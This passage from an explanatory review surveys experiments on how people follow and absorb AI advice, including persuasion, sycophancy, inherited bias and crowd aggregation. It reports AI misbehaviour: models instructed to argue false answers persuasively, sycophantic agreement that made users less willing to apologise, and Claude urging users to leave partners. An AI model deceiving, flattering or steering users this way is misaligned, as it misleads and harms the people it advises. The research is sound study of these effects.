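People also have to ask for an answer before they can follow it. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed in a code before time ran out. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time. In the two rounds with a four-character code, 29 people saw it twice, 12 saw it once and 28 didn't see it at all. If everyone had been equally likely to consult the AI, about 34 would have seen it once.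 So a model's bias may mostly affect the people who use it regularly.

This unevenness also makes control harder. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theory, an advisor who can't tell which people have consulted a second AI can't fully correct for its influence. If half the people have consulted one and trust it about as much as the participants did, the advisor typically misses the target by about 16% of the distance between the target and the second AI's answer.

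### When people have no answer of their own

The formula for weight on advice requires a first estimate, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to study how a chatbot affects whether people answer "I don't know". They asked six questions about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always make something up. Stronger models often answered correctly, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed to name the vehicle that the character Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

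In the first experiment, participants without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the answers right without the model and 9.2% with it. Their average confidence, measured in one of the experiments on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers, or never looked for them, because the model offered a wrong one.

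Small payments improved accuracy somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded them of this before every question, they consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. In the last experiment, where the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, the payments raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, which was still only about half the accuracy of people with no AI.

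A person who says "I don't know" will often wait or look further before acting. If the same person takes the model's answer, they have no first estimate to weigh against it, so the weight on advice is in effect 1. Egocentric discounting therefore protects people least on the questions they know least about.

These experiments measured how readily people follow a model, but not whether it moves them all in the same direction. In most of them, a participant saw one of three stored wrong answers, chosen at random. Marcoccia and colleagues also deliberately made the advice wrong, and they don't know whether a model that is usually right would reduce how often people say "I don't know" by as much.

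### Track records and feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to ignore a model that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. The first four conversations gave the advisor a good or bad track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

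In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant felt unsure, and participants learned the right answer after every conversation. An advisor that had been right all four times persuaded 95% of them. One that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%, when about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, which was the same but without the feedback, the track record made no difference: the advisor persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

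The third experiment was a harder test. In the last conversation, the advisor argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some participants had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many participants gave up their correct answer.

| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Advisor previously right | Advisor previously wrong |
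|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. With feedback, participants became much better at resisting an advisor that had misled them. Without it, nearly half of those who had a conversation followed an advisor that had been wrong every time. (The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so there is no reason to think that a bad record made the advisor more persuasive.)

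People rarely get such quick and clear feedback outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice come late, and that a failed job application can have many causes. The shop owners would see their unsold stock within a month or so and could learn to distrust the model, but someone who followed biased pension advice might not find out for thirty years.

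The conversations are better evidence about persuasion than about question answering, because GPT-4.5 had a position to defend and could fit its arguments to whatever the participant wrote. The one-line hints are closer to Karnofsky's tool, a program that prints its best estimate, and they influenced far fewer people. An ordinary chatbot gives reasons for its answer but hasn't been told to win an argument, so its effect probably lies between the two.

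The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who got the same instructions. Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a person. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisors. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after four correct answers and 55% after two, while human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%.

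*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) found nearly the opposite. The researchers showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, labelled as the record of an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. The two studies' results may differ because of what the advisors wrote. Herold and colleagues varied only the label, but in the other study GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and much more likely to contain mathematics. Human advisors in that study sometimes defended a correct answer with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, and a participant who learned that the answer was right may not have given the advisor much credit.

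Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Among participants who were correct, the more confident were also harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that a model would persuade 82% of correct people who were 50% confident, but 60% of those who were 90% confident.

Professional experience may protect people from a model's influence less than one would hope. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which estate agents valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but most agents denied being influenced. No AI was involved, and a listing price is not quite advice, so the study shows only that experts can give weight to a number without knowing it.

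### Investment choices

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants believed that a bank provided it and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. Human advisors with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

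Greubel and colleagues made their chatbot take a side, but models can lean in one direction without such instructions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Korean participants chose from eleven pension products and could revise their portfolios after seeing a recommendation from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios and GPT-4o more cautious ones. If a chatbot's provider replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o, all its users would start getting more cautious advice at once, even if nobody had intended this.

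Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She had their questions, the assistant's answers and their real trades. Customers began using the assistant at different times, so she could compare those who had started with those who had not. Adopting it increased their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those who had been least diversified.

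These investors moved in a consistent direction and were better off for it, so steering need not be harmful. But customers chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they already planned to tidy up their portfolios. In that case, the assistant didn't cause all of the change.

Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that users often followed an AI's advice about their own lives, but that doing so did not improve their well-being. Evidence of this kind depends partly on people's own reports of what they did, which are less reliable than trading records.

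### Donations that did not change

In one experiment, people liked a chatbot's advice, but it did not change what they did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. This chatbot had no answer to argue for, unlike GPT-4.5 in the persuasion experiments, so the experiment is a better guide to ordinary use.

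Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The best predictor of a participant's final donation was the amount they had in mind before the conversation.

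This could mean that people ignore advice on moral questions, or that the model did not push them strongly in one direction. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. Telling every participant to do the same would have pushed them all strongly towards generosity. In conversation, though, the model named an amount only 64% of the time, and its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues think that it came to resemble the human advisors by accommodating each user's point of view.

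So participants heard little that would have moved them far from where they started. At a weight of 0.4, someone who meant to give £30 would raise the donation by about £27 on hearing £97, but by less than £3 on hearing £36.70. Each group's average had a margin of error of about £4, so the experiment could have missed an effect of £3. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants would have resisted a firm recommendation to give everything away.

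### How sycophancy weakens a common direction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. In the donation experiment, the chatbot affirmed what the participant intended to do in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and it never openly challenged anyone.

Suppose a model would answer d if it knew nothing about the user, but moves a fraction s of the way towards the user's first opinion x. Its answer is then

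a = d − s(d − x),

and a user who gives this answer a weight of w changes their mind by

w(a − x) = w(1 − s)(d − x).

The user's discounting and the model's sycophancy multiply. If w is 0.4 and s is 0.9, the user's decision moves only 4% of the way from their own view to the model's original view. If we take the £30.40 that people gave without advice as a typical first preference, the model's average suggestion was about nine-tenths of the way from £97 to that amount, which is consistent with s near 0.9. This rough estimate attributes the whole change to agreement with the user, but the model may also have suggested less for other reasons, such as a participant telling it they were short of money.

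Suppose one donor plans to give £10 and another plans to give £60. A model that always recommends £97 pulls both donations upwards. With s at 0.9, the model instead recommends about £19 to the first donor and £64 to the second, so their donations stay far apart and neither changes much. This weakens steering, because the outcome now depends mostly on what people wanted before they asked.

Models sometimes abandon a position they were instructed to defend. Jones and colleagues found that their persuader models gave up a false assigned position in 11% of conversations when the participant disagreed from the start, compared with 2.6% when the participant already agreed. Across all conversations that began with disagreement, the models succeeded 8% of the time when they gave up their position and 71% of the time when they kept it. But the newer model, GPT-5, gave up in none of its 702 conversations,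 so developers can probably train or instruct a model to hold its position.

A model can flatter a user without giving way on its answer. In the same conversations, persuaders who opened with flattery were more likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

Sycophancy also doesn't weaken a bias when the user states no opinion for the model to agree with. A shop owner who writes "I was thinking of ordering 95" may get an answer close to 95, but one who only asks how many units to order gets 110, like everyone else. Most of the film questions also included no opinion from the user.

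A model's agreement can itself push users in a common direction when they tend to want the same thing. Most people in a quarrel would like to hear that they were right. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that Myra Cheng and other researchers published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. The model took a different side in each quarrel, but many users could still end up apologizing less. Requarth reports that the 11 models in the study affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came mostly from Reddit, where users like to argue, but their own experiment also found that the model agreed more than people did.

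Participants in the *Science* study also trusted sycophantic answers more and were more willing to use the model again. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 95,000 prompts that 1,015 people had written to sycophantic and other models over a longer period. People using sycophantic or biased models more often asked for a judgment or decision on a personal matter, rather than for information to help them decide for themselves. If they later ask about something on which they have no opinion, the answer will reflect the model's own bias in full.

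## How a model's bias becomes the user's own

Weight on advice measures how far people move toward the model's answer while they can see it, not what they will think later when they face a similar question alone. People who only followed the answer go back to their own judgment once it is gone, but people who adopted the bias behind it repeat the error on new cases without the model.

Suppose a shop owner has relied on the model's answer of 110 for so long that the owner's first estimate has risen from 100, the correct number, to 104. At a weight of 0.4, the owner now orders 104 + 0.4 × (110 − 104) = 106.4 units. An experimenter would still measure a weight of 0.4 and miss the model's influence on the first estimate. If the company then corrects the model so that it answers 100, an owner whose first estimate had stayed at 100 orders the right number immediately. An owner whose estimate had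 risen to 104 orders 104 + 0.4 × (100 − 104) = 102.4 units, and 400 such owners buy 960 units too many because of an error that is no longer in the model.

Psychologists have proposed several ways a user could adopt a model's bias. People may pick up a rule from the model's examples, much as a trainee learns from a supervisor. They may write an argument with the model's help and then come to believe it. Or they may forget where an idea came from and take it for their own.

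### Learning from examples

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. Some participants also saw a recommended diagnosis above each picture, supposedly from an AI system. The recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 pictures but always wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

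In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the recommendations misjudged 35% of these critical pictures, compared with 6% for people working alone. The researchers then showed everyone 25 more pictures without recommendations. The people who had seen them earlier still misjudged 18% of the critical pictures, compared with 5% for the others. In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% with the recommendations to 33% without them.

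The participants who misjudged 33% of the pictures with 40% dark cells misjudged only 1% of those with 60%. They seem to have learned the rule implicit in the recommendations, which was to treat a picture as mostly dark even when only 40% of its cells were dark. Vicente and Matute consider the possibility that people were just slow to start paying attention again, but careless participants should misjudge both kinds of picture about equally often, because both are equally lopsided.

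The unassisted phase also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which participants had not seen before. People who had worked with the biased recommendations classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of the bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In the later experiment the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. Paying closer attention can't show which way to classify an evenly split picture, so these results are further evidence that participants had learned a rule.

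Noticing mistakes was not enough to protect people. In the later experiment, 81% of participants said they had spotted errors in the recommendations. Practice did not protect them either. People who began by doing the task alone misjudged 7% of the critical pictures, then 37% once the recommendations appeared.

The same researchers found the effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In one of its three experiments, people who had used the biased system without any warning misjudged 24% of the critical pictures once they no longer had it, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), who believed that a group of clinicians had unintentionally picked up a model's criteria after repeatedly seeing its predictions.

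### A bias that nobody chose

Vicente and Matute made up the recommendations themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead let a bias arise during training. Fifty people glimpsed groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then classified 65% of new groups as sad.

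The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the data give few other clues, a program can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and finding that it then called every group sad.

Fifty new participants worked alongside the original network for 300 trials. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed with them, which measures how often they followed it. Their first answers are a better measure of whether they adopted its bias, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. Before they worked with the network, 49.9% of their answers were "sad". In the last 50 trials with it, 61.4%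 of their first answers were "sad".

When other participants saw answers from people instead of the network, their own first answers barely changed. Whether participants believed their partner was an AI also mattered. First answers were "sad" 55% of the time in the last block, both when Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's and when they presented human answers as an AI's.

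This is better evidence about systems without goals than most chatbot experiments are, because the network had learned only to match a set of answers. Nobody had rewarded it for changing people's minds or chosen the direction of its bias, but the bias still appeared in its users' judgments.

People adopt only part of a model's bias, at least at first. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, with help from a program that overstated the figure by 25 points on average. Their own estimates, given before they saw the program's, were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before they started using it. In a longer follow-up, their error was 5 points, about a fifth of the program's. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although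 the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at a series of the generated pictures, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. It did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

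### Writing an argument and then believing it

Earlier psychology research had found that getting people to write in a certain way could change what they thought. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch applied this idea to AI. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

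People whose views shift after writing with a biased AI assistant might simply have learned something from its arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested this explanation in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Of these, 1,485 wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). Some wrote without AI help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers set up to favor testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions.

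On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so information alone doesn't seem to explain the shift.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change.

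Williams-Ceci offers three explanations for why writing might have this effect. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written. They may infer what they think from their own words. Or the arguments may be fresher in their minds. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. But in the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. If writing was the cause, the suggestions must have changed what these people wrote in their own words.

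The experiments show what could happen if ordinary autocomplete favored one side, but not whether it does, because the researchers chose which side the assistant took.

### Mistaking a suggestion for one's own idea

Psychologists call it "source monitoring" when people keep track of where information came from, such as whether they saw it, worked it out or heard it from somebody. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) lists misattribution among the things that can go wrong as people think more closely with AI. The paper's argument is theoretical, but an earlier experiment on moral advice bears on it.

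For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

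The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which side the majority took. It made little difference whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, and many of them must have been wrong. Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. But the judgments people said they would have made without the advice differed according to the advice they had read, in most cases by about as much as their actual judgments did.

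Krügel and colleagues conclude that people adopted ChatGPT's moral stance as their own. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because each person judged one dilemma once, with the advice fresh in mind. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, those who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had skimmed the advice were probably influenced less by it.

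Ikeda followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people (*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, 2024). ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but judgments based on negative emotions were particularly resistant to it, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

If an AI advises half its users one way and half the other, it changes individual judgments without steering the group. ChatGPT's advice may not have stayed evenly split. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on the same two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favorable to sacrificing one person for the good of several. If so, ChatGPT would have pushed more of its users in the same direction.

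### Whether warnings help

Three-quarters of the people who saw the biased writing suggestions described them as reasonable and balanced. In the second writing experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

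Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, which used the same tissue task, had more mixed results. In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others learned that 80% were right, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often each group misjudged the critical pictures.

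| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told 80% right | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, but never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who had read it followed the bad recommendations almost as often as people who hadn't. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected them from adopting the bias, because the warned group did not later make significantly more errors than people who never had AI help. But the warned group did not make significantly fewer errors than the unwarned group either, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the warning protected them. None of the three experiments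 provides good evidence that a warning stopped people from extending the bias to the evenly split pictures.

Warnings may have worked better here than in the writing experiment because the diagnoses were easier to check. Someone who distrusted a diagnosis could look at the picture again and see which color was more common, but there is no similar way to check an argument about the death penalty.

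Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This should keep its suggestions from shaping his first draft, but it may not stop him from gradually learning its bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, and their answers still drifted toward its bias.

### How long the effect lasts

None of these experiments tested people again on a later day. Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", but their participants continued the task without the recommendations in the same session. Their 2026 online experiments took about 14 minutes. These studies do test persistence in a narrow sense, because people faced new pictures without the AI. The Stable Diffusion experiment does too. In the face and dot tasks, people judged new cases, but the AI was still giving answers between them.

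In the writing and trolley experiments, people gave an opinion only on the topic they had just written or read about. The second writing experiment spanned several weeks, but those weeks came before the writing. An opinion that has shifted by half a point minutes after an essay may shift back within a week, or repeated use may push it further. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, calls for studies that repeat the advice over many dilemmas to see whether people eventually adopt an adviser's moral outlook.

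### Signs of adoption in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use outside the laboratory by analyzing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They used a program that summarizes conversations without showing them to researchers, and had Claude itself rate each relevant conversation for three risks, which they call "disempowerment potential": that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions that did not fit the user's values.

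Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

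These figures describe risk. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, about 720, and signs of actions against the user's values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, since people may never return to tell a chatbot what happened.

The two groups of cases look a lot like following and adopting. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They had followed the model without making its judgment their own. Most of those who took up false beliefs expressed no regret, even when those beliefs had led them to end relationships or confront people. They also kept rating their conversations favorably, whereas people who had acted on the AI's scripts gave lower ratings than average. So a developer who relied on users' complaints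 would hear more about following than about adopting.

But each record covers only one conversation, so nobody can tell whether the beliefs lasted. The beliefs also often came from the users themselves. Claude most commonly risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already suspected, and it rarely invented claims outright. Such sycophancy usually does little to push users in the same direction. It is easier to imagine Claude's moral judgments doing so. In some groups of conversations about relationships, Claude repeatedly called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave.

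Most people keep more control than this. In a pilot program described by Anthropic (2026), Stanford researchers studied conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, the user set the direction, and users generally adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. That should limit how often people follow a model blindly, but it may not stop them from adopting its bias, since the writing assistant shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of its words.

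## Why a shared error survives when a group pools its judgements

A wholesaler's total orders, a committee's vote and a market price all combine many people's judgements. Pooling usually makes a group more accurate than its members, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But if everyone picked up the same error from the same model, nothing offsets it, and it stays in the combined result however many people take part.

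### Averages

In the earlier example, every shop owner started from the correct figure of 100 units. Real owners would have to guess. Suppose each owner's first estimate is off by a random amount, as often too high as too low, with a spread (standard deviation) of s = 20 units, and that one owner's error has no connection with another's. The model's answer is too high by b = 10, and every owner gives it a weight of w = 0.4. An owner whose first estimate was wrong by e then orders an amount that is wrong by

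(1 − w)e + wb.

The owner has got rid of part of the original error and taken on part of the model's. If we average the orders of N owners, their own errors mostly cancel, but wb is the same for everybody and doesn't shrink at all. The expected squared error of the average is

w²b² + (1 − w)²s²/N.

The square root of this is the typical error, which the table compares with s/√N, the typical error if nobody consults the model.

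| Number of owners | Typical error of their average without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 4.0 |

Consulting the model is good for each owner, whose typical error falls from 20 units to 12.6. It is bad for the average of all 400, whose typical error rises from 1 unit to about 4. In general, the group does worse with the model once

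N > (2 − w)s² / (wb²),

which is 16 in this case. Adding more owners doesn't help much after that. The average of 25 owners who ignore the model has a typical error of 4, and no number of owners who consult it can do better.

Which of these errors matters depends on the situation. An owner with a full storeroom cares about that shop's own order, which the model has improved. The wholesaler cares about the total, which would typically be wrong by 400 units without the model but is wrong by about 1,600 with it. If the shops could easily sell their spare stock to one another, the total would matter more to the owners too.

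Even owners who understood all this would have little reason to stop asking the model. If they know roughly how large the model's errors are but not their direction, each owner minimizes their own error by giving the model's answer a weight of s²/(s² + b²), or 0.8. At that weight, an owner's typical error is only 8.9 units, but the average across all 400 owners is off by 8. A weight of about 0.01 would make the average most accurate. But one owner who ignored the model to improve the total would hardly change it and would place a worse order.

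When a group does worse with a model, the loss can still be tiny. If the model's answer were only one unit too high, 400 owners would still do better with it, and the group would need more than 1,600 members to do worse. With a million owners, a bias of just over 0.04 units would be enough to make the average worse, but the average would still be so accurate that nobody would notice.

The formula assumes that everyone gives the model the same weight. If weights vary for reasons unrelated to people's own estimates, the average weight determines how much of the model's bias reaches the group's average. But Liu and Sinchaisri saw some sign in their experiment that people give more weight to advice far from their own view. The model's answer is above most owners' estimates, so the owners furthest from it are mostly those who guessed low. If they give it more weight than the others do, the average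 will rise by more than 4 units.

A forecasting experiment illustrates the gain to individuals. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One version gave high-quality advice, while another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates (how often events of that kind usually happen). Both made people's forecasts between 24% and 28% more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Without one question that had an unusually large effect on these figures, the high-quality assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

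So people can benefit from advice even when it has a known flaw, as a single shop owner does in the example. But these individual gains don't tell us whether a large group's average judgement would improve.

### The effective number of people

Another way to describe the damage is to ask how many independent people a group is worth. If N people's errors have the same spread and any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

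N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

people with independent errors of that spread. When r is 0, this is simply N. When r is 1, it is 1, because everybody makes the same mistake. For any r in between, it can never exceed 1/r, however large the group. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives a more general rule for groups in which some people have more influence than others.

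Suppose the shops use the model for many products, and it is about 10 units too high for some and 10 too low for others. After consulting it, an owner has an expected squared error of 160, of which 16 comes from the model and is shared by all the owners. The correlation between two owners' errors is therefore 16/160, or 0.1. Even this low correlation makes the 400 owners worth only 400/40.9, or about 9.8, independent people, and an owner who compared notes with a neighbor might not notice it.

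### Majority votes

A vote works differently from an average. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for a majority vote to be more accurate than the individual voters. Each voter must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. When voters are independent, the improvement is very fast. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a lower limit for an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, where p is above one half:

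probability that the majority is right ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

Suppose 401 shop owners vote on whether a new product will sell, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose the owners can ask a model that is right 80% of the time, and each has a 50% chance of copying its answer. An individual owner is then right 70% of the time instead of 60%. But when the model is wrong, the half who copy it are wrong too, and 60% of the other half are right, so about 30% of the votes are correct. The majority is almost always wrong in those cases, so the majority's accuracy falls to about 80%.

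If each owner had only a 10% chance of copying the model, 54% of the votes would still be correct on average when the model was wrong. The majority of 401 would overrule it about 95% of the time, and a larger electorate would do so more often. In this example, the vote can remove the model's error as long as fewer than one owner in six copies it. An average, however, retains some of the bias at any weight above zero. Aksu proves more generally that a shared cause of error limits a large group's accuracy exactly when it can push voters below an even chance of being right.

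### Committees that made fewer shared errors

A shared adviser doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital judge whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. The AI was a classifier trained on confirmed diagnoses, so it is closer to a system without goals than a chatbot is. It was right about 25 of the 30 scans. Some trainees had its help in a short workshop beforehand, some while judging the scans, some both times and some never.

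He and colleagues then grouped the answers of trainees who had received the same help into simulated committees of three. They compared the accuracy of each committee's majority vote with the accuracy expected if the members' errors were independent.

| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
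| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, committees fell 5.1 points short of what independent voters would have achieved. Committees that used the AI while judging fell 2.3 points short, or 2.0 if they had also used it in the workshop. So the errors of people who used the same AI had less in common than the errors of people who used none.

This probably happened because inexperienced trainees tend to misjudge the same difficult scans. The AI was right about most scans, so it corrected many errors that the trainees would otherwise have shared. The trainees also didn't copy it blindly. Those who had the AI's help only while judging disagreed with it on 67% of the cases it got wrong, but on only 23% of those it got right.

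Committees whose members had AI help only in the workshop fell 6.4 points short, more than committees with no AI help did. This would be expected if people who learn from the same annotated examples pick up the same rule, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. But the difference is small, and the committees with workshop help were still more accurate than those with no AI.

Committees of three can't show what would happen in a large group. In the shop example, three owners would also do better with the model than without it, and a group does worse only when it has more than 16 owners.

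### Errors that people already share

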